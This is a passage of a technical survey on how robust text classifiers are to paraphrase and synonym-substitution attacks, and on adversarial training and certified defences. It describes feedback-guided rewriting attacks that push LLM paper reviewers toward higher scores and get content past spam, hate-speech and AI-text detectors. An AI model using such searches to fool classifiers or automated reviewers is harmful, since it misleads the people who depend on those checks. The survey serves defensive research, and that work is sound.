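A certificate covers the worst text in its perturbation set, so a low average flip rate is not enough. Suppose that each paraphrase of a text changes the label with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k paraphrases changes it is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each paraphrase independently has a 2% chance of changing the classifier's label, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten paraphrases and 87% with a hundred. But results for paraphrases of the same text are not independent, because some texts lie close to the boundary between labels and others lie far from it. The true figure will therefore usually be lower for someone who samples at random. An attacker who can see the result of each attempt and learn from it may do better than random sampling.

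Pfründer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama which label to aim for and showing it the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. On the first attempt, 53.8% of the invented stories passed as true, compared with 35.4% for plain paraphrases. Within ten attempts, 90.6% of the invented stories passed. In the other direction, the search got only 4.2% of the true stories to pass as invented.

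The 4.2% reflects a weakness of the attacker, not robustness in the classifier, because human writers given the same task and feedback made 52.2% of the true stories pass as invented. The human writers added and removed the cues that the classifier associated with lying, while Llama's rewrites moved towards truthfulness whichever label it was aiming for. A test that uses a single language model as the rewriter can therefore miss a whole class of failures.

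The difference between ordinary paraphrases and those found by search also appears when a language model gives a score instead of a label. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) studied automated reviewers of scientific papers, built on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, and changed only the papers' abstracts. For papers written for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the average score was 4.2 out of 10 with the original abstracts and 4.6 with ordinary paraphrases. When the rewriting model was given the scores of its earlier attempts, the average rose to as much as 6.4.

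The baseline used as many paraphrases as the search, so the gains came from the feedback. Scores also rose with reviewers that the search had not used. Across the conferences, the original abstracts had an average score of 2.7. The paraphrased abstracts averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search, and between 3.2 and 3.8 with the others. Keeping the choice of reviewer secret would therefore give only partial protection.

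*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. A method that combined unguided changes, such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases, caused misclassifications on at most about 1% of the texts. When the model rewriting the texts received feedback over several rounds, the success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 25% to 97%, depending on the task and the method.

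These results are for 2024 models, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current models. They show that a classifier can seem almost immune to unguided rewriting and still fail often against a search for rewrites that fool it. However, Sultana and colleagues used a language model to check whether each rewrite stayed close to the original. A rewritten insult may be too mild to count as hate speech, in which case the classifier was right to change its label.

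### A human study of 290 rewrites

Whether such flips are errors depends on how often the rewrites keep the true label. Casadio and colleagues examined this on two data sets, for the rewrites they used to build their certified regions. One data set, R-U-A-Robot, mixes questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human with similar-looking questions that do not. The other contains medical and non-medical queries.

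They drew 290 pairs of original and rewritten sentences from these, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. Vicuna wrote 100 of the rewrites, 50 for each data set. Simple rules produced the other 190 by inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating characters, or by deleting, repeating or reordering words. For the robot questions, the rules also added negations, changed tenses, and switched words between singular and plural.

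Two annotators judged all 290 pairs. They rated how similar the meanings were from 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same) and rated grammar from 1 (not understandable) to 3 (perfect). They also said whether the original label was still correct, with "unsure" as a third option. Each cell below gives the first annotator's result and then the second's.

| Rewrites | Meaning rated 3 or 4 | Grammar rated perfect | Label still correct |
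|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data, by rules | 86%, 84% | 57%, 8% | 88%, 85% |
| Robot data, by Vicuna | 74%, 76% | 96%, 98% | 78%, 70% |
| Medical data, by rules | 96%, 80% | 60%, 10% | 90%, 98% |
| Medical data, by Vicuna | 74%, 70% | 100%, 94% | 88%, 74% |

Vicuna's rewrites were almost always grammatical, but they kept the label less often than the clumsy rule-based edits did, so a fluent sentence can be a worse test case than a garbled one. For the robot questions, the two annotators judged the label wrong in 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rewrites. For the medical questions, they judged it wrong in only 4% and 0%, but the second annotator was unsure about 26% of the rewrites.

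The annotators often disagreed about which rewrites had kept the label. Casadio and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters always give the same score and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The correlation was 0.29 for labels and 0.43 for grammar. Agreement on meaning was moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69. The annotators disagreed about grammar partly because only one of them counted misspelled words as ungrammatical.

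The 0.29 may make agreement on labels look worse than it was. The answer sheet coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. If the calculation used these codes as numbers, it counted a disagreement between "yes" and "unsure" as bigger than one between "yes" and "no". The measure also tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same. Even so, the annotators' individual percentages differ by up to 14 points for the same group of rewrites, which is a lot of uncertainty for texts that are supposed to share one label.

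A rewrite can stay close in meaning to the original and still change the label. In one pair, the original supposes that a computer can feel emotions, then asks "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" The rewrite ends "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the pair as highly similar, and both said the label had changed. The original asks about the chatbot itself, a question the chatbot must answer honestly, but replacing "you" with "it" makes the question a general one about machines.

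The sample was small, and Vicuna is much weaker than current models, so its error rates are not a reliable guide to theirs. But the robot/"you" problem can occur even in well-written rewrites, because any generator used to produce text with a similar meaning can remove the one detail that determines the label.

### Automatic judges of sameness

People cannot check millions of rewrites, so researchers usually use a program. The most common check is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original sentence and the rewrite. Casadio and colleagues kept a rewrite if this similarity was above 0.6. Depending on the encoder and the class of query, between 83% and 93% of Vicuna's medical rewrites passed, although the annotators gave only 74% and 70% of their sample one of the top two ratings for meaning. For Vicuna's rewrites of questions about being a robot, the pass rate at the same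 threshold was 67% with one encoder and 82% with another.

Cosine similarity also drops only slightly after small edits that can change the meaning. About 99% of the word-level edits to these robot questions passed. There were six kinds of edit, with about 2,890 edits of each kind, and only 131 edits in total failed with the smallest encoder. Even if all 131 were negations, at least 95% of the negated questions passed. Negating a question is often harmless, since "Aren't you a robot?" asks much the same as "Are you a robot?", but negating "The film is good" reverses the label. Casadio and colleagues also measured how many words and word sequences the sentences shared, but a good paraphrase can score poorly on this because it uses different words.

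A language model can replace the similarity score, but it also makes mistakes. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama, acting as the judge, gave high similarity scores to rewrites that were much shorter than the original and contained only fragments of it. They recommend GPT-4o instead. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) compared ratings from people and a language model for sentences rewritten to reverse their sentiment. The average rating for naturalness was 0.68 from people and 0.97 from the model, while the average for how well the rest of the meaning survived was 0.78 from people and 0.58 from the model. Making such a judge stricter would not be enough to correct it, because it rates naturalness too high and preservation of meaning too low.

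Errors in judging whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning matter most when a study looks for the worst paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos used one small model both to write the paraphrases and to check which kept the meaning. On a standard benchmark, its precision for highly similar pairs was above 90%, so up to a tenth of the pairs it accepted could have been wrong. If 5% of accepted paraphrases are faulty, a set of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Their measure counts a changed prediction on any paraphrase in the set, so a single faulty one can make a robust classifier look fragile.

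Their opening example is a doubtful paraphrase. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. The second sentence implies that the user asked for something unsafe, which the first does not. But both are harmless refusals, so the guard model was still wrong to mark the second as unsafe.

A search can also exploit the judge's mistakes, because it keeps any rewrite that changes the output and passes the check. Kaneko had three doctoral students rate 64 abstracts for sameness of meaning, from 0 (completely different) to 2 (the same). An existing attack with no check on meaning averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. The search that did check it averaged 1.7 or 1.8, about the same as ordinary paraphrases. So in that study, the search got its higher scores without changing the meaning more than ordinary paraphrases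 did. But an average of 1.7 means the rater saw some change in at least 15% of the abstracts.

Better judges may not settle whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, since people also disagree about borderline cases. Four of the researchers in Wu and colleagues' study checked 282 rewritten claims and found 81.8% consistent with the original. Their agreement was 0.25 by the kappa statistic, which discounts agreement expected by chance, but 0.71 by a measure that is more reliable when most answers are "yes". They agreed that few rewrites changed the meaning, but not on which ones did.

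This makes it hard to turn "all paraphrases of x" into a perturbation set. One option is to include every text that a chosen similarity model accepts, but Xu and colleagues point out that a set defined by a neural network is difficult to analyse. They proposed a set with two conditions instead:

B(x) = { u : ppl(u) ≤ λ · ppl(x) and cos(R(u), R(x)) ≥ ε }

Here ppl is perplexity, a language model's measure of how unlikely a text is, and R is the sum of the vectors of a text's words, excluding common function words. The limits λ and ε control fluency and similarity separately. The set admits the reordered headline about Turkey more readily than a limit on changed words would. But a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so "The critic praised the director" and "The director praised the critic" have the same R. The fluency condition does not solve this problem because both sentences are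 fluent, and computing perplexity still relies on a neural network.

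## How adversarial training sets its perturbation budget

Adversarial training has to search a set of perturbations for every training example, often hundreds of thousands of times. Searching all fluent sentences with a similar meaning that often would take too long. Most methods therefore change individual words, and many change only the words' embeddings, where the classifier's gradients show which way to move.

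Let X be the list of embeddings for the words of a text, and δ a list of displacements, one for each word. Training then looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

This is the min-max objective from the first section, with a ball around X as the perturbation set. The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the words' squared displacements, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest length allowed.

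The usual way to estimate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, describe a training step that works like this:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss fastest: δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection back into the set.
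4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until δ has moved K times.
5. Adjust θ slightly to lower the loss at X + δ, using the original label y.

Finding δ this way takes K forward and backward passes through the network. FreeLB also collects the gradients for θ at each ascent step and updates the model with their average, so the model learns from K perturbed copies of the text.

Step 5 always uses the original label, and nothing in the procedure checks whether that label still fits. Suppose a review consists of the single word "good", and that the embeddings have only two dimensions:

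- "good" is at (2, 2).
- "bad" is at (2.3, 1.6), a distance of 0.5 from "good".
- "enjoyable" is at (1.2, 2.6), a distance of 1 from "good".

A ball of radius 0.6 around "good" contains "bad" but not "enjoyable", and any ball large enough to reach "enjoyable" also contains "bad". A smaller budget only partly avoids the problem. Let ε be 0.4 and α be 0.3, start from δ = 0 for simplicity, and suppose the loss rises fastest in the direction of "bad". The first step moves δ to (0.18, −0.24). The second moves it to (0.36, −0.48), which has length 0.6, so the projection shrinks it to (0.24, −0.32). The displaced vector for "good" is then (2.24, 1.68), which is 0.1 away from "bad", and the update trains the model to classify it as positive.

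If the training data also contain the review "bad", labelled negative, the model must classify every point within 0.4 of "bad" as negative. The two balls overlap, because their centres are 0.5 apart and their radii add up to 0.8. No classifier can satisfy both requirements unless training moves the two words further apart.

### A ball around the word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow brought this kind of training to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), using a single step of length ε. Their embeddings had a layout similar to the example's. In a film-review classifier trained without adversarial changes, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", behind "great" and "decent", and "enjoyable" was not in the top ten. They ranked neighbours by the angle between vectors, so a ball might reach the words in a slightly different order. The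 embeddings came from a language model trained to predict words from their context, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns.

Adversarial training moved "bad" down to 19th place among the nearest neighbors of "good". With random noise instead of the worst-case displacement, it was still sixth. Adversarial training separated the two words because the sentiment labels required conflicting predictions wherever the perturbation balls around them overlapped. It would probably separate them much less in a classifier that sorts news by topic, because "good" and "bad" carry almost no information about the topic.

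Miyato and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Their method reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, compared with 7.20% for random noise. They did not offer it as a defence, pointing out that a displaced embedding corresponds to no word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues also wanted better accuracy, and their method raised BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4.

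Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text edit can, but this holds only for edits that fit inside the ball. If rewording "The film is good" as "I enjoyed this movie" moves each of the four embeddings by 1, the total distance is √4 = 2, while "The film is bad" may be only 0.5 away. A five-word paraphrase cannot be written as X + δ, because δ has one displacement for each of the four original words.

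The value of ε is also hard to interpret. The budget is shared across the text, so one word can move by the full ε, or 25 words can each move by a fifth of it. If all of a model's embeddings double in length, the same ε is half as large relative to the distances between words. Miyato and colleagues normalise the embeddings to prevent this, but FreeLB does not, so the same ε can allow larger relative changes in one model than in another.

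The number of steps can also limit the perturbation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, trained BERT to classify news articles with several values of ε and then attacked it with TextFooler. With PGD training, accuracy under attack was 21.8% for ε = 0.01, 43.6% for 0.1 and 45.2% for 1, while accuracy on unaltered articles stayed around 95%. Removing the ε limit gave the same result as setting it to 1. K steps of length α can move δ by at most Kα, so once ε exceeds Kα, the step count sets the budget.

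### The region between a word and its synonyms

A ball extends equally in every direction, although a word's synonyms may all lie on one side of it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, and Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, use the convex hull of the synonyms instead, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the embeddings of a word and its listed synonyms are v₁ to v_m, the hull consists of every weighted average

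w₁v₁ + … + w_m v_m, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

In the two-dimensional example, the hull of "good" and "enjoyable" is the straight line between them. This line excludes "bad", but any ball around "good" that includes "enjoyable" also includes "bad".

The search is also simpler because it needs no projection. Training gives each synonym an unrestricted number u_j and sets its weight to w_j = exp(u_j) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_m)). The weights are positive and add up to 1 whatever values the gradient steps produce, so the point stays inside the hull.

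The two methods treat the space between words differently. Zhou and colleagues' method, DNE, starts from random weights and then follows the gradient. It relies on the assumption that every point in the hull keeps the meaning of the sentence. Readers can't check this, because a point halfway between "good" and "enjoyable" is not a word. DNE also widens the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, though with less weight. This brings back the problem Jia and colleagues had when chains of similar words linked "good" to "terrible", although meaning can drift less over two links than over a long chain.

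ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, adds a penalty that pushes the search towards weights concentrated on a single real word. For one small film-review classifier, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, the WordNet-based attack described earlier, and from 80.6% to 82.2% on unaltered reviews. Without the penalty, training had apparently wasted much of its effort on points between words. But when the penalty was too strong, the search found weaker attacks, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell again.

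A third approach keeps the round region but fits its size to the synonyms. *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to each word's embedding, scaled to the distance between the word's listed synonyms, and lets training reduce the noise where it does too much harm. In the example, noise large enough to reach "enjoyable" would often move the embedding near "bad".

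When training perturbs a word within the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, the synonym list sets the budget. DNE and ASCC both build this list from the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep antonyms apart. A word with no listed synonyms has a hull of one point, so training does not prepare the model for any replacement of it. Perturbations within the hull also leave the number and order of words unchanged.

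Dong and colleagues compared these sets on film reviews, using the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A classifier with ordinary training was 88.5% accurate on unaltered reviews and 1.0% accurate under attack. Training with a ball gave 84.6% and 20.1%. Training for interval bounds, which encloses the synonyms in a box and is covered in the next section, gave 76.8% and 64.7%. ASCC gave 82.5% and 79.0%, a gain over ordinary training of 78 points under attack and a loss of 6 on unaltered reviews. However, the attacker chose replacements from the same lists that ASCC had used in training.

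### Real substitutions searched during training

Adversarial training can also use actual rewritten texts. SP-Defense, described earlier, does this for single-word changes. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) allows up to 10% of the words to change and searches for the worst combination. The average film review in its data has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, which gives about 10⁶⁴ possible versions.

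The search keeps a queue of altered reviews, ordered by the model's confidence in the correct label. It takes the review with the lowest confidence, tries further substitutions and adds the results to the queue. If one line of changes fails, it can return to an earlier version, which TextFooler cannot do. To save time, it first masks words to find a promising position, then tries synonyms only there. For the average review, this takes about 100 trials per step instead of about 350.

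Adversarial training has to repeat the attack as the model changes. The older practice was to attack a trained model once, add the altered texts to the training data and train again. Alzantot and colleagues did this, and their retrained model was no more resistant than before. Ivgi and Berant compared this method with attacking the current model at every training step, so that newly attacked reviews made up half of each batch. Accuracy under attack rose from 41.2% to 54.3% with a single round of attacks and to 78.9% with repeated attacks. Adding eight random variants of each review raised it to 60.9%, more than the single round did.

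Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 93.4% to 94.2%, but training took 270 times as long. FreeLB took less than twice as long as ordinary training and reached 62.5% accuracy under attack.

When adversarial training substitutes words, the budget consists of the share of words that may change, the synonym dictionary, and the filters that decide which substitutions fit the sentence. Every rewrite the budget allows is a text that people can read and judge. They can therefore look for substitutions that reverse the label, which would teach the model an error. When Ivgi and Berant looked at the substitutions TextFooler permits, they found one that replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing", giving "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study", which training would have labelled positive.

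The researchers tightened the filters and asked 25 graduate students to label the results. The students correctly labeled about 98% of the original film reviews and 96% of the attacked versions. On yes-or-no questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, they correctly labeled 89% of the originals and 83.5% of the attacked versions, so the same kind of filter let through more rewrites that changed the correct label.

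### Testing on changes that training left out

A classifier's score under attack depends heavily on which changes the tester allows. Li and colleagues trained BERT with FreeLB on a collection of film reviews, as did Ivgi and Berant, and both studies let attackers change at most 10% of the words. The model scored 29.4% under TextFooler in Li and colleagues' study and 62.5% under the combined attacks in Ivgi and Berant's. The studies differed mainly in the replacements they permitted. Li and colleagues allowed up to 50 per word, while Ivgi and Berant allowed an average of 3.6 after strict filtering.

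Even with a fixed set of permitted texts, the score depends on how well the attacker searches it. Ivgi and Berant tested their film-review classifiers with four search methods, all choosing from the same substitutions:

| Training | Unaltered reviews | Random search | TextFooler | Alzantot and colleagues' attack | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 73.1% | 70.2% | 54.1% | 49.9% |
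| Against TextFooler | 93.8% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Against best-first search | 94.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% | 81.9% | 79.0% |

The classifier trained against TextFooler looks strongest when it is also tested with TextFooler, but it loses 14.5 points against the queue-based search. Training against the better search helped with all four methods. This is good evidence that the protection does not depend on one search algorithm. However, all four methods draw on the same set of texts, and Ivgi and Berant left open whether the protection carries over to other sets.

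Li and colleagues tested one such change by giving the attacker a different synonym list from the defender. These are their results for BERT on news articles:

| Training | Unaltered articles | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% |
| FreeLB without the limit ε, 30 steps | 95.1% | 51.5% |
| DNE, same list as the attacker | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| DNE, different list | 93.9% | 28.7% |
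| ASCC, same list as the attacker | 91.4% | 39.0% |
| ASCC, different list | 92.3% | 28.2% |

When the defender's and attacker's synonym lists differed, DNE's gain over ordinary training shrank from 25.8 points to 9.6, and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. About 70% of the words in the defender's list still appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

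Some of the loss may come from the quality of the defender's synonym list. The attacker's list came from embeddings adjusted to keep opposites apart, while the defender's came from the unadjusted version, which probably taught the models some false synonyms. FreeLB needs no list, and with a larger region it did better than both. But against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements, accuracy fell slightly with the larger region, from 43.9% to 41.8%.

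Newer methods still rely on synonym lists. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms, yet they build their own set from each word's nearest neighbours, as does *S-GBT* (2026). Bouri and Saoud also leave out paraphrases because, they argue, attacks on whole sentences typically fail to preserve the meaning. This reason is weak, since annotators in Casadio and colleagues' study found that most of Vicuna's rewrites kept the meaning.

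*Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) reports on a detector of AI-written text that was trained with noise added to its inputs. On kinds of text it had not seen in training, the detector identified 91.25% correctly after a program replaced a fifth of the words with synonyms, but only 68.73% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing may be unusually damaging here because it replaces the style that a detector relies on, whereas a reworded film review keeps its opinion. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how large the gap would be for sentiment classifiers.

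A detector can still do poorly against an attack its developers knew about in advance. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition whose entrants had the programs that produced the attacks. Their detectors did well against many attacks, such as deleted articles and extra spaces, but scored only 60.6% on paraphrases and 61.3% on synonym replacements. Preprocessing can remove extra spaces but cannot recover the original wording of a paraphrased text.

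Training on paraphrases also seems to give limited protection. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results by relevance. Paraphrase training had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes made rerankers easier to fool with simple edits. PGD training with a larger ε forced attackers to change more words but did not reliably help against inserted content. Training on inserted content gave the clearest protection against it, but usually helped less against the other attacks.

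The idea of coverage explains why a better score under the training attack can mean little for rewrites in general. Suppose a share C of a text's meaning-preserving rewrites lies inside the perturbation set. If the model labels a share a_in of those correctly, and a share a_out of the rest, then

share of all rewrites labelled correctly = C · a_in + (1 − C) · a_out

If C is 10% and a_out is 60%, raising a_in from 80% to 100% raises the total only from 62% to 64%. Training may also change a_out, in either direction, but a test inside the set cannot measure that. A claim about the worst rewrite is even harder to support, because one failure outside the set refutes it. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) notes that inserting a single word takes a text outside any guarantee about substitutions. Such an insertion also takes the text outside the sets used here.

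Adversarial training may work better on larger models, even if the perturbation set stays the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers from two model families, with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Size alone did not reliably protect the classifiers from attack. In one family, a strong attack fooled the smallest film-review classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but some larger spam filters were easier to fool than smaller ones.

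Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples, but more computing power, to reach the same robustness through adversarial training. Larger models also often resisted a new kind of attack better than smaller ones. The attacker still had the advantage at every size tested, because the attack succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. That advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers suggest it could eventually disappear. Their attacks only add 10 or 25 word pieces to the end of the text, so the perturbation set contains almost no paraphrases. The trends therefore cannot be used to predict how larger models would handle a reworded review.

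## Certificates from bounding the network over synonym lists

Adversarial training cannot rule out that an untried combination of synonyms would still fool the classifier. A computer can try every combination only for short texts or short lists. If each word in a 100-word review has four substitutes, each position has five options, counting the original word, and the review has 5¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁵³ years.

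Limiting the number of changed words helps only while the limit is small. In a 100-word text with four synonyms per word, exactly p words can change in C(100, p) · 4^p ways, where C(100, p) counts the choices of p positions. That gives 400 versions for one change, 79,200 for two, about 10 million for three and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for ten. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) tests every one-word replacement, then every pair, and so on until it finds a version that changes the label. If a user stops it early, it still returns the largest number of replacements it has shown cannot change the label. It works with any network because it needs only the classifier's outputs, but there are soon too many versions to test.

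The alternative is to calculate limits on what the network can output without running it on each text. In 2019, Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both did this with interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. It has four steps:

1. Give each word a list of permitted substitutes, including the word itself.
2. Enclose the embeddings of the words on each list in a box, by recording the smallest and largest value of every coordinate.
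3. Push these lower and upper bounds through the network one operation at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. For an operation that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, apply the operation to both ends.
4. Compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still wins, no combination of listed substitutes can change the label.

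The bounds cost about as much as running the network twice, however many combinations the lists allow.

### A three-word example

Take the review "really good film", and suppose that each word's embedding is a single number:

| Original word | Permitted words and their values | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| "really" | "really" 1, "truly" 0 | 0 to 1 |
| "good" | "good" 3, "great" 4, "fine" 2 | 2 to 4 |
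| "film" | "film" 0, "movie" 1 | 0 to 1 |

The lists allow 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 texts. A linear scorer adds the three values to get t, subtracts 1 to get the score, and marks the review positive if the score is above zero. The original scores 1 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 3. Adding the lower ends of the intervals gives 2 and adding the upper ends gives 6, so t lies between 2 and 6. The score therefore lies between 1 and 5, and the scorer marks all 12 texts positive. The lower bound is exact because "truly fine film" scores 1.

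The bound can be loose even for a linear scorer when embeddings have more than one dimension. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "good" was at (2, 2) and "enjoyable" at (1.2, 2.6). The box around them has a corner at (1.2, 2), where there is no word. A scorer that adds the two coordinates gives "good" 4 and "enjoyable" 3.8, but the lower bound is 3.2, the score at that corner.

Now return to single numbers and add a hidden layer with two units:

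h₁ = ReLU(t), h₂ = ReLU(t − 3), score = h₁ − h₂ − 1

Since t lies between 2 and 6, h₁ lies between 2 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 3. The lower bound on the score is then 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the certificate fails, even though each of the 12 texts scores 1 or 2. The bound combines h₁ = 2, which requires "truly fine film", with h₂ = 3, which requires "really great movie". No text produces both values, but the intervals contain no information about which words led to which value.

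### Training a network that is easy to bound

Jia and colleagues dealt with this looseness by training the network to have tight bounds. They minimised

(1 − c) · L + c · L_max

where L is the ordinary loss, L_max is the highest loss the interval bounds allow, and c sets the balance between them. Both c and the size of the boxes grew gradually during training. Starting with full-sized boxes cost 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. The network also learned to rearrange the word embeddings so that each list fitted its box more closely. Without this step, or with the boxes drawn before it, certified accuracy on film reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

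Jia and colleagues used the lists described earlier, with up to eight near neighbours for each word. At test time, they removed substitutes that made the text much less likely under a language model, but they kept all substitutes during training. They judged every substitute against the original text and let each position change only once, so that meaning could not drift through a chain of replacements.

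The experiments tested classifiers on two tasks, labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and, in SNLI, deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

| Data and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
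| IMDB, convolutional | Random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, recurrent | Interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | Random substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | Interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

These figures come from the preprint, which rounds the two IMDB baselines to 8% and 35%. The abstract of the conference version by Jia and colleagues gives 12% and 41% for the same baselines. Both versions report that interval training reaches 75% accuracy under attack on both tasks.

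On SNLI, training on random substitutions came within 6.5 points of interval training's accuracy under attack, so much of what interval training added there was the certificate. On IMDB, where reviews are longer and allow far more combinations of substitutions, interval training also made accuracy under attack much higher. It nearly eliminated errors that required changing many words. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly on reviews the network had already been unsure about. Before the attack, the network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% of the successfully attacked reviews under ordinary training.

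Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Once the network was trained, calculating certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

Huang and colleagues allowed only a few substitutions per text. A box would be wasteful here, because it would also contain texts with every word changed. They used a smaller shape instead. Let x be the embeddings of the original text, p_m the embeddings after one particular substitution, and k the maximum number of substitutions. The shape is the convex hull of x and all the points

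x + k · (p_m − x)

For k = 2, a text with substitutions a and b in different positions has the embeddings x + (p_a − x) + (p_b − x). This is the midpoint between x + 2(p_a − x) and x + 2(p_b − x), so it lies inside the hull. Passing each corner of the hull through the first layer gives that layer's bounds, and ordinary interval arithmetic bounds the later layers.

They tested shallow convolutional networks on short film reviews, with synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases. The synonym lists were short enough that they could also check every permitted text. With up to three synonyms replaced, the interval-trained network classified 76.5% of reviews correctly in every version, compared with 74.6% after adversarial training and 69.8% after ordinary training. Interval training thus beat adversarial training by 1.9 points, but it was 3.3 points less accurate on unaltered reviews. With up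 to three typos, it reached 73.1%, compared with the 25.8% given earlier for adversarial training, and was 4.8 points less accurate on unaltered reviews. Interval training therefore helped much more against typos, which gave the attacker more variants to choose from.

### Deeper networks and transformers

Looseness in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a layer simply rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees:

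(a, b) → ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2)

Rotation leaves the true set of values the same size, but a square box must be √2 times as wide to contain the rotated square. If the method draws a new box after every layer, the box is 64 times too wide after 12 layers. Real layers do more than rotate, and training can counteract some of the growth. But Jia and colleagues suggest a similar effect for recurrent networks, which pass information through one step per word. Sun and Ruan also cite loose bounds as the reason interval methods are hard to extend to networks as large as BERT.

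Linear relaxation reduces the problem by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the three-word example, h₁ equals t, because t is never negative. The curve for h₂ lies below the line from 0 at t = 2 to 3 at t = 6, so h₂ ≤ 0.75(t − 2). Substituting both gives

score ≥ t − 0.75(t − 2) − 1 = 0.25t + 0.5

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 2, where it equals 1. This bound is exact, and it certifies the network that interval bounds could not. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) applies this kind of bound to synonym lists built as in Jia and colleagues' study, but limits how many words can change.

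Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, are harder to bound because of their attention layers. An attention head gives every word a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one word's query and another's key determines how much the first word draws on the second. If both words can change, the method has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for these networks. It used linear relaxation, and its bounds were significantly tighter than interval bounds.

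For one query coordinate q and one key coordinate k, their upper bound is the plane

q · k ≤ k_max · q + q_min · k − q_min · k_max

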